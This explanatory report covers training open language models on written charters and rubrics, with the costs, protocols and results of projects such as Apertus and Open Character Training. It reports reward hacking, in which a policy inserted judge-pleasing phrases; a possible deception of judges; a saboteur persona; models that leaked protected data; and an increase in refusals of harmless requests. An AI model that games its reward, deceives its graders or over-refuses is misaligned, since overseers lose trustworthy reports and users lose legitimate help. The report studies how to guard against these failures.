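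*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen team, trains a policy to predict what a computer system would return after a command. A judge gives each prediction up to 25 points and, for some of the data, a program gives either 0 or 25. The team combines the two scores at a ratio of 9 to 1. During training, the policy learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The team responded by using the program checks, requiring exact matches for predictable content, and showing the judge only the prediction, not the policy's reasoning.

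If the ratio works as a weighted average, the program can change a prediction's reward by at most 2.5 points. A prediction that gets 25 from the judge and fails the program's check ends up with 22.5, while one that gets 20 and passes ends up with 20.5. The check, at a tenth of the reward, therefore can't offset the error when the judge overrates an answer by 5 points. If a community has a requirement that every answer must meet, making it an essential criterion offers stronger protection.

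A value statement contains more checkable parts than it might seem to.

| What members want | Value to extract | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A working number for legal aid | The telephone number | A program, using the group's list |
| No invented deadline | Any deadline the answer gives | A program, using the facts in the prompt |
| A lawyer before the parole officer | The recommended contacts, in order | A program, after a model lists them |
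| A respectful explanation of the risk | None | A judge |
| A ruling on whether "always" applies when no lawyer replies | None | Members, whose decision then guides the judge |

The third row fixes the main fault of the keyword script, because a model that lists the recommended contacts can recognise "you don't need a lawyer" as advice against seeing one. The model can still misread an answer, so members should check a sample of its lists. Programs are suitable for checking facts, names and order, but the last two rows contain much of what makes the principle a value.

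Length is easy to check too. In *Judging the Judges*, 42.9% of answers from the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini reached a 4,000-character limit. A length penalty reduced this to 0.2%, and the score on the 1,000-prompt test rose from 0.296 to 0.314. A group should set the length at which the penalty starts high enough that an answer can still mention a lawyer, a deadline and a helpline.

### Limiting the amount of training

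The evidence for a KL penalty is weak. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked no better than stopping training early, and it did not prevent the decline in the Meta and Yale experiments. *Judging the Judges* and Yu and colleagues both trained without one.

One reason may be that the penalty depends on how unusual a change is, not on whether it is an improvement. If a behaviour starts with probability $p$, making it universal requires a KL divergence of at least $\log(1/p)$. Suppose 5% of a policy's answers already use the phrase "legal counsel", but only 1% advise calling a lawyer first. Putting the phrase in every answer requires a divergence of at least 3.0, while giving the right advice every time requires at least 4.6, so the minimum penalty is lower for the exploit than for the improvement.

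LoRA also limits how much the policy changes, by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. In *Judging the Judges*, LoRA cut the share of answers reaching the length limit from 42.9% to 1.4% with almost no loss of score when GPT-4o-mini was the only judge. With the Gemini and DeepSeek ensemble, it lowered the score from 0.330 to 0.295. LoRA requires fewer computing resources, but it may also prevent the policy from benefiting from a better reward.

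Early stopping has stronger support. Without dropout, Yang and colleagues' medical policy peaked at 31.2 around step 240, higher than the 30.1 that dropout preserved later on. In science, the peak without dropout was 67.5, ten points above the later average with dropout. Stopping at the right time therefore helped more than dropout, although dropout reduces the harm from stopping too late.

It is hard to know when to stop training. Yang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a reference judge, which costs 20 times as much per input token as the training judge. This is affordable for occasional checks. If grading one answer takes 2,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, grading 200 answers costs about $1.80 at the prices they list. The self-internalisation gap could provide a cheaper warning between checks.

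Each check is noisy, so a group shouldn't stop training after one small drop. It should save the policy at every check, wait for two or three lower scores, and return to the version that scored highest. That highest score will be partly luck. Yu and colleagues chose among ten saved versions using the same benchmarks on which they reported results, which probably inflated their scores somewhat. A group can avoid this by keeping a second set of questions for the final test.

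A reference judge can also be fooled, so people need to compare some answers themselves. Zhang and colleagues describe periodically collecting fresh human feedback as the standard remedy for over-optimisation, but a slow and expensive one. A small group could limit this to 50 held-out questions, with members comparing an answer from the current policy to one from the best earlier version without knowing which is which. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 33 to 17 would happen about 3% of the time. A comparison of this size can detect a serious decline but not a slight one.

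### A protocol for a small group

The steps below combine the methods that have the best evidence or the lowest cost. The last column shows where researchers have tested each step. No study has tested all the steps together.

| Step | What the group does | Where it has been tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Members write at least six criteria for each type of question, including faults, and mark the essential ones | Written rubrics in medicine, science and chat; essential criteria on image questions |
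| 2 | A program checks names, numbers, deadlines and order | Image questions and simulated computer systems |
| 3 | Members compare two excellent answers and add what separates them | Chat, medicine and finance, with a model making the comparison |
| 4 | Two judges from different companies score each answer, and the software drops those they dispute | Medicine; no significant gain in science |
| 5 | The software drops 30% to 50% of the non-essential criteria at each step | Medicine and science, without exempting any criteria |
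| 6 | A reference judge scores 200 held-out questions every 20 steps | Medicine and science |
| 7 | Members compare answers blind four times during training | Human feedback on helpfulness and harmlessness, but not on a community's charter |
| 8 | Members read disputed answers and revise the rubric before the next run | Chat and science, with a model revising the rubric during training |

Only step 7 has been tested on anything close to values. If the group can't do every step, steps 1, 6 and 7 should come first because they show whether the reward is failing. Step 5 can wait until the rubrics are long enough.

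The computing could be inexpensive. Each 100-step run in *Judging the Judges* took about eight hours of H100 time, which would cost $16 at the price implied by Olmo 3's training bill. A 300-step run on a similar model would cost about $48 for GPU time, $13 for two judges and $27 for 15 reference checks. The four blind comparisons would take 20 hours of members' time if three members each spent two minutes judging every pair.

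The group should decide in advance what to do when the checks conflict. If the reference judge prefers the new policy and members prefer the old one, they should stop training and read the answers, since the policy may have learned to deceive both judges. If members disagree among themselves, the charter may have left a question open, such as whether to wait for a lawyer when the deadline is near. More training can't settle that question, so members have to decide it before the next run.

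## Open models trained on written values: projects, results and costs

Several teams have trained open models on written values. In most of these projects, researchers wrote or chose the values themselves. The projects don't include Anthropic's experiment with a public charter, which used a closed model, or Community Models, which never trained a policy.

### Apertus and the Swiss AI Charter

Apertus is a family of fully open models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The first version came out in September 2025 in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* how they wrote the Swiss AI Charter for the models. The charter has eleven articles in a little over two pages, on subjects such as preventing harm, resolving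 value conflicts, collective decision-making and human agency. It draws on Swiss constitutional values, including neutrality, federalism and consensus-building.

The developers then surveyed 163 Swiss residents, about 88% of whom passed an attention check. Respondents said how far chatbots should follow each article. Agreement, excluding neutral answers, ranged from 92.6% for the article on professional boundaries to 99.4% for the articles on response quality and on sound reasoning. The developers report an average of 97.3%, but their figures for the eleven articles average about 96.4%.

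Approval this high is weak evidence that the charter reflects anything particular to Switzerland, since few people anywhere would object to clear and accurate answers. Respondents ranked reasoning and verified facts far ahead of the other articles in importance, and placed collective decision-making, long-term orientation and resolving value conflicts relatively low. Residents also judged only the charter's wording. They were not shown two answers and asked which one followed it, so the survey could not reveal misunderstandings like the one over "least scary" in Collective Constitutional AI.

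During training, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored answers to uncontroversial prompts. For moral, political, social and cultural questions, Qwen3-32B read the whole charter and rated each answer from 1 to 9. As in RaRE, the software averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities.

The charter's clauses are numbered so that a judge can link its assessment to the text, but the rating prompt requires the judge to answer with only a number, without explanation. A resident who disagreed with a score could not tell which clause had lowered it.

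To test the judge, the developers had Qwen3-32B make a good answer worse step by step, then checked whether the judge's scores fell in the same order. Comparing answers in pairs worked slightly better than rating them one at a time. To save computing, they rated all the answers singly and compared only the top five in pairs. The judge was also Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so training relied on that model's interpretation of neutrality. The test shows that the judge can recognise flaws the same model introduced, but not that it applies the charter as Swiss residents would.

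### From a charter score to a trained model

Apertus then learned from these scores through *quantile reward policy optimisation* (QRPO), an offline method. It replaces each score with a rank. Before training, the policy writes ten answers to a prompt, and a new answer's quantile $q$ is the share of those ten that score no higher. An answer that beats nine of them gets 0.9. The policy minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(q-b\log Z-b\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right],\qquad Z=b\,(e^{1/b}-1)$$

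where $b$ is the strength of the KL penalty divided by the answer's length, about 0.03 on average. The loss reaches zero when the policy has multiplied each answer's starting probability by $e^{q/b}/Z$. With $b=0.03$, this factor is about 33 for an answer at the top, 1.2 for one at 0.9 and two in a million for one in the middle. That target is about as far from the starting model as best-of-33 would be, though training may stop well short of it.

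Ranking solves the problem of a judge that gives nearly everything a 7, but it can amplify noise, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation can. The method worked about as well as DPO for the smaller model and better for the larger one.

The charter's effect on this first version is hard to determine because the developers didn't add a benchmark for charter alignment until the next release. They also recommend a system prompt that includes a summary of the charter, so a user who notices charter-like behaviour can't tell whether it comes from training or from the prompt.

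### A charter stage without a score

Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe the second version, released in October 2026, in *Apertus 1.5*. They are not the team behind Rubric-ARM. After supervised training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, both models went through online DPO, in which the policy writes new answers throughout training and a judge, here Qwen3.6-27B, picks the best and worst for each prompt. The judge scored only helpfulness. The 8-billion-parameter model then went through a separate stage for the charter.

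That stage gives the policy no reward at all. The policy answers a prompt, and Qwen3.6-27B reads the answer together with the charter and writes advice on how to follow the charter more closely. The software adds this advice, $f$, to the prompt and recalculates how probable the model finds each token of its original answer. Training then pulls the model without the advice towards the model with it, by reducing

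$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big)$$

at each position $t$, where $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far.

Suppose the policy tells the man who missed his curfew to "ring your parole officer", and a judge given Second Life Project's charter advises it to put legal aid first. With that advice in its context, the policy might lower the probability of "parole" after "ring your" from 0.8 to 0.3 and give "lawyer" most of the difference. Training moves the policy's probabilities without the advice towards these. The policy has no total score to inflate, but it still learns any mistakes in the judge's advice.

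The table follows the smaller model through its training stages.

| Benchmark | Supervised training | Verifiable rewards added | DPO added | Charter stage added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter alignment | 33.4 | 34.3 | 56.8 | 66.7 |
| AlpacaEval | 20.0 | 20.6 | 32.7 | 42.7 |
| MATH-500 | 43.2 | 47.0 | 54.2 | 50.2 |
| Tool use | 32.2 | 39.8 | 52.9 | 48.2 |

The largest gain in charter alignment, 22.5 points, came from DPO with a judge that considered only helpfulness. The charter stage added 9.9 points. This makes sense if the benchmark covers the whole charter, because several articles require qualities that any good assistant should have. But then a high charter score may be weak evidence that a model follows the articles that distinguish this charter. Second Life Project would face the same problem if it averaged scores for its principle about legal counsel with scores for principles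 about clarity and respect.

The 9.9 points may also be somewhat inflated, because charter alignment is one of the benchmarks Xu and colleagues used to guide their choices, and they tuned the judge's instructions by hand over successive runs. On six benchmarks they never consulted, the model's average fell from 52.6 to 51.7 during the charter stage.

The team also tried having the policy criticise its own answers. This aligned the model better with the charter (a win rate of 73.2%, against 67.4% with the Qwen judge) but lowered mathematics performance by roughly 3%, so they kept the Qwen judge. They released the 70-billion-parameter model without a charter stage because early runs had made it worse at mathematics. After the release, they traced the problem to inconsistent settings for splitting text into tokens. Once they corrected the settings, the charter stage raised the larger model's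 charter alignment by 2.4%.

The alignment stages also made both models much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The charter stage used 8,354 prompts, all about safety, because the charter affects those answers most. That choice would be risky for people on parole, whose ordinary questions are about searches, drug tests and missed curfews.

### What an outsider found

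The project publishes a checkpoint from every stage, so others can test them. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) placed the records of three invented people in the system prompt of services such as a hospital's patient portal, with an instruction never to share anyone else's data. When a user directly asked for another person's social security number and diagnosis, the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 disclosed protected data in 26% of cases and the larger model in 4%. When the user supplied a wrong value and asked for a correction, the rates were 96% and 95%. Two Gemma 4 models disclosed data in 1% and 0% of the same cases.

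Privacy is part of the charter's eighth article. Both models failed this test almost every time, although only the smaller one had been through the charter stage. Otroshi Shahreza also found that post-training did not consistently improve safety. The experiment tested only whether the models followed a confidentiality instruction, but it shows how a model's charter score can rise while the model still fails badly on something the charter protects.

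*Thomson* (2026) describes a sovereign model, one that a country or institution develops under its own control. Its developers rejected commercial constitutions in favour of one from the Public AI project, which invites public contribution and debate. They call alignment with this constitution an aspiration and don't claim that the model fully adheres to it.

### Eleven personas

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) set out to change a model's character, including its apparent values. They wrote a constitution for each of eleven personas, made up of about ten first-person statements such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". Eight of the personas mostly concern manner, such as being sarcastic, poetic or nonchalant. The other three concern values more directly. One puts the flourishing of humanity first, one loves all living beings, and one is a saboteur that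 hides malice in helpful-sounding advice.

GLM 4.5 Air, a larger open model, read the constitution and answered prompts in character, and the model being trained answered the same prompts without the constitution. DPO used GLM's answers as the chosen responses and the other model's as the rejected ones. No model scored any answers for training. As with Olmo 3's preference pairs, each answer's label depended only on where it came from.

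In the second step, the trained model wrote 10,000 reflections about its own character, including letters and biographies, and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then trained it to imitate this text. They did this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

To measure the change, the researchers gave each model two traits and told it to adopt one without revealing which. GLM 4.5 Air then guessed the choice from the answer. After 25,000 answers, they ranked about 150 traits by how often a model chose them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. This convergence is encouraging because preference data often failed to remove the differences between base models in Christian and colleagues' reward models. But most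 of the traits describe manner, such as "methodical" or "colloquial", and GLM 4.5 Air had also written the training answers.

The researchers also tested whether the models would easily lose the new character. In one test, they told the models to drop any role-play and respond naturally. On average, a classifier still identified the trained character more reliably than one produced by a system prompt or by adjusting the model's internal activity. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation and the trained model continued from there. The classifier's F1 scores for the continuation were as follows.

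| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO and self-written text | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

This kind of robustness matters to a community, because a chatbot that abandons its principles when a user says "be yourself" is of little use. But the classifier measured whether an answer sounded like the persona, and a model that sounds warmer could still tell the man who missed his curfew to go to his parole officer. In the researchers' example, someone asks where to buy steroids, and the caring, poetic and casual models all steer away from the request in their different voices.

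Maiya and colleagues report that training had little effect on general ability, except with the saboteur persona. Most of their figures support this. One exception is TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where the Qwen model's score fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the flourishing persona, whose constitution calls for telling hard truths. They acknowledge that using models as judges may make the evaluation circular and that human raters would strengthen it.

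### Claude's constitution as 329 criteria

In the Apertus projects, the judge had to weigh the charter's articles against each other. *From Constitutions to Control* makes that weighing visible by scoring each criterion separately. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, each with a definition, a scale, a source passage and notes for the grader. Scores on most criteria rarely varied in the experiments, so the researchers used 89.

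They split opposing criteria into separate items. Overly harsh feedback and overly soft feedback each got an item, as did developing liberal arguments and developing conservative ones, because a single item for "balance" can't distinguish an answer that argues both sides well from one that argues neither.

The weights came from rankings. Each model to be trained (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B or GPT-OSS 20B) scored a pool of answers on every criterion, then read the full constitution and ranked the same answers. The researchers fitted weights $\beta_j$ so that the weighted sum of criterion scores, $r(y)=\sum_j\beta_j\phi_j(y)$, predicted the rankings. Their formula extends Bradley–Terry to more than two answers. The probability that an answer comes first is

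$$P(y\text{ first})=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(y')}}$$

so answers with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would come first 67%, 24% and 9% of the time.

For each prompt, the software chose the answer with the highest reward from the fixed pool, and the model learned to imitate it. To steer the result, the researchers changed one or two weights in the reward and chose again from the same pool.

The researchers first shifted weight from liberal to conservative argument. All three models moved in the intended direction, and the Gemma and Qwen models reached or passed both ends of the range that existing models cover. Training used questions on 18 political topics, and the shift also appeared on seven topics left out of training, including abortion, guns and climate. In a second experiment, a higher weight on helpfulness made the models fulfil more of each request, including harmful requests. The researchers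 could therefore adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, but could not remove the trade-off. The two controls were largely independent, although more helpfulness made some models more liberal.

This is probably the section's most useful result for a group with a charter. If members decide that legal caution should count for more, they can raise its weight, keep the scores they have already paid for, and retrain. But whoever controls these weights can also shift a model's politics by changing one number, so a group would want to publish them along with the charter.

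### Two biases in the labels

Anthropic's constitution discourages sycophancy, but the sycophancy weight fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive, which means that Gemma tended to favour flattering answers even when given the constitution. Qwen's weight was near zero and GPT-OSS's was negative. The fitted weights made Gemma's preference visible, whereas an ordinary reward model could have contained the same preference without anyone noticing.

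Agreement alone is a poor measure of sycophancy because the user may be right, so the graders compared each answer with a new answer to the same prompt without the user's opinion. Penalising sycophancy on the poems and mathematical solutions used in training also reduced it on essays that argue a position.

To test gender bias, the researchers had a model recommend one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, to a person whose name indicated a gender. They deliberately corrupted the training labels by flipping a growing share of the preferences to favour the stereotypical job. Policies trained with ordinary reward models became more stereotyped as the share grew, and the bias spread to film recommendations. Policies trained with the criteria barely changed. The rubric has an item for treating people differently by gender but none for which gender benefits, so the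 flipped labels could do little to make the reward favour the stereotypical job.

This protection has a drawback for communities. A reward that can represent only what its criteria describe will also miss legitimate preferences that nobody wrote down. If members consistently choose answers that avoid the word "offender" and no criterion mentions it, the weights can't capture that preference.

### Survey majorities and parking permits

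*CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes its values from the World Values Survey. It selects 62 questions on which countries' prevailing opinions differ and turns each country's most common answers into statements. The norms for Turkey include the view that work should always come first, even if it means less spare time. Nobody in Turkey wrote or approved that statement as a rule for a chatbot, and people who answered differently have no influence on the reward.

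During training, GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with the relevant norms and scored it +1 if it supported at least one, −1 if it contradicted any, and 0 if it was unrelated or evasive. The policy, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, was trained with GRPO on 500 questions for each of nine countries. Its average similarity to the countries' survey answers rose from 72.5 to 82.8, where 100 is a perfect match. Supervised training on example answers reached 79.5. The norms and this test both came from the survey, but the policy also did better on most comparisons in two other benchmarks.

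Zhao and colleagues labelled 101 answers by hand to check the reward, and GPT-4o-mini matched their labels 81% of the time. All the answers came from the untrained model and all the norms were Chinese, so the check can't show whether the reward stayed accurate as the policy changed. In one of their examples, the trained model is asked whether people who have cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care. It answers yes and adds, "In Iraqi cultural values, family is very important". The researchers see such answers as evidence that the model has internalised the norms. It could equally have learned that naming a norm earns a point, since a charter-based reward seems likely to encourage that kind of recitation.

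A thesis on Amsterdam's parking-permit system used a similar approach for one civic value, transparency. It used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on a rubric of six qualities, including completeness, citing sources and admitting limits. On 300 questions from residents, an independent language model chose the trained model's answers over those of a supervised version 61% of the time. Completeness rose by 21.6% and source attribution by 19.5%, while factual accuracy fell by 6.6%. No human raters checked these results. The thesis treats the trade-off as a tension between democratic values. Another explanation is that the rubric rewarded saying more, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs.

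### How hard each project optimised its signal

| Project | Source of the values | Training signal | New answers during training? | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | Developers | Charter score from Qwen3-32B | No | 163 residents on the wording |
| Apertus 1.5, 8B | The same charter | Written advice from Qwen3.6-27B | Yes, for 117 steps | The same survey |
| Open Character Training | Researchers | Answers written in character | No | None |
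| *From Constitutions to Control* | Anthropic | Weighted criteria, scored by the model in training | No | None |
| CultureRL | Survey majorities | +1, 0 or −1 from GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 101 labels by the researchers |
| Amsterdam thesis | Its author | Six-part rubric | Yes | None |

The first and fourth projects could reward only answers that already existed. In *From Constitutions to Control*, the pools for measuring bias and political lean held between two and nine answers per prompt, so training applied roughly as much optimization pressure as a small best-of-N. Under those conditions, a policy has little chance of finding a way to exploit the reward. The researchers say that on-policy training might produce reward hacking and that they did not test it. Apertus 1.5 used newly generated answers in its charter stage, but at one-fiftieth of the preceding stage's learning rate.

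The remaining two projects, CultureRL and the Amsterdam thesis, trained on-policy against a judge's score. Other researchers have seen policies exploit their judges in this setting, and these two projects had some of the least thorough checks. Neither project's published results compare a reference judge's verdicts with the training reward during training, so they don't show whether either policy exploited its judge. The projects that applied less optimization pressure show that training on written values can work under those conditions, but not that a charter-based reward would still work under more pressure.

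### What the runs cost

The next table converts published hardware and hours into dollars at $2 per GPU-hour, the rate implied by Olmo 3's training bill. The Apertus figures assume that every stage used four processors per machine, as the charter stage did. Apertus's processors may cost more than that rate to rent.

| Run | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps with two judges rented online | About 8 | $16, plus $4.46 in judge fees |
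| 4-billion-parameter policy with an 8-billion-parameter reward model | 20 to 27 | $40 to $54 |
| Charter stage of Apertus 1.5, 8 billion parameters | 256 | $512 |
| Online DPO of Apertus 1.5, 8 billion parameters | Under 1,152 | Under $2,304 |
| Online DPO of Apertus 1.5, 70 billion parameters | Under 6,912 | Under $13,824 |

Part of the difference comes from the number of answers. The run with the small reward model scored about 61,000, while the charter stage generated about 120,000 and online DPO for the smaller Apertus model generated about 2.9 million. A third of the machines in that last run were used only for judging, and they kept up because the judge rated answers without long reasoning. NVIDIA gives a figure of 10 seconds per answer for a reward model that reasons first. At that rate, scoring 2.9 million answers one at a time would take over 8,000 hours. Even with many answers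 scored at once, such a judge could push a large run into thousands of GPU-hours.

Scoring answers on many criteria also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma alone, *From Constitutions to Control* needed about 2.35 million item grades, enough for some 26,000 answers with 89 criteria each. The grades can be reused when the weights change, so later adjustments take much less compute than the first run.

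A project costs more than a single training run, because developers rarely get the settings right the first time. *From Constitutions to Control* released 445 trained versions of its three models. Ten attempts at something like the Apertus charter stage would cost a community about $5,000. CultureRL ran on two A100 processors, an older and cheaper type, so a group with a small model could experiment for less.

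People's time is harder to price. The Apertus 1.5 report lists 23 people in its core team, though most of their work had nothing to do with the charter. These projects describe little human labelling, with a survey of 163 people in one case and 101 labelled answers in another, because models did nearly all the judging. If a community wanted its members to write rubrics by hand for 3,000 prompts, the 500 hours needed would be worth $10,000 at $20 an hour, about twenty times the computing cost of the Apertus charter stage.
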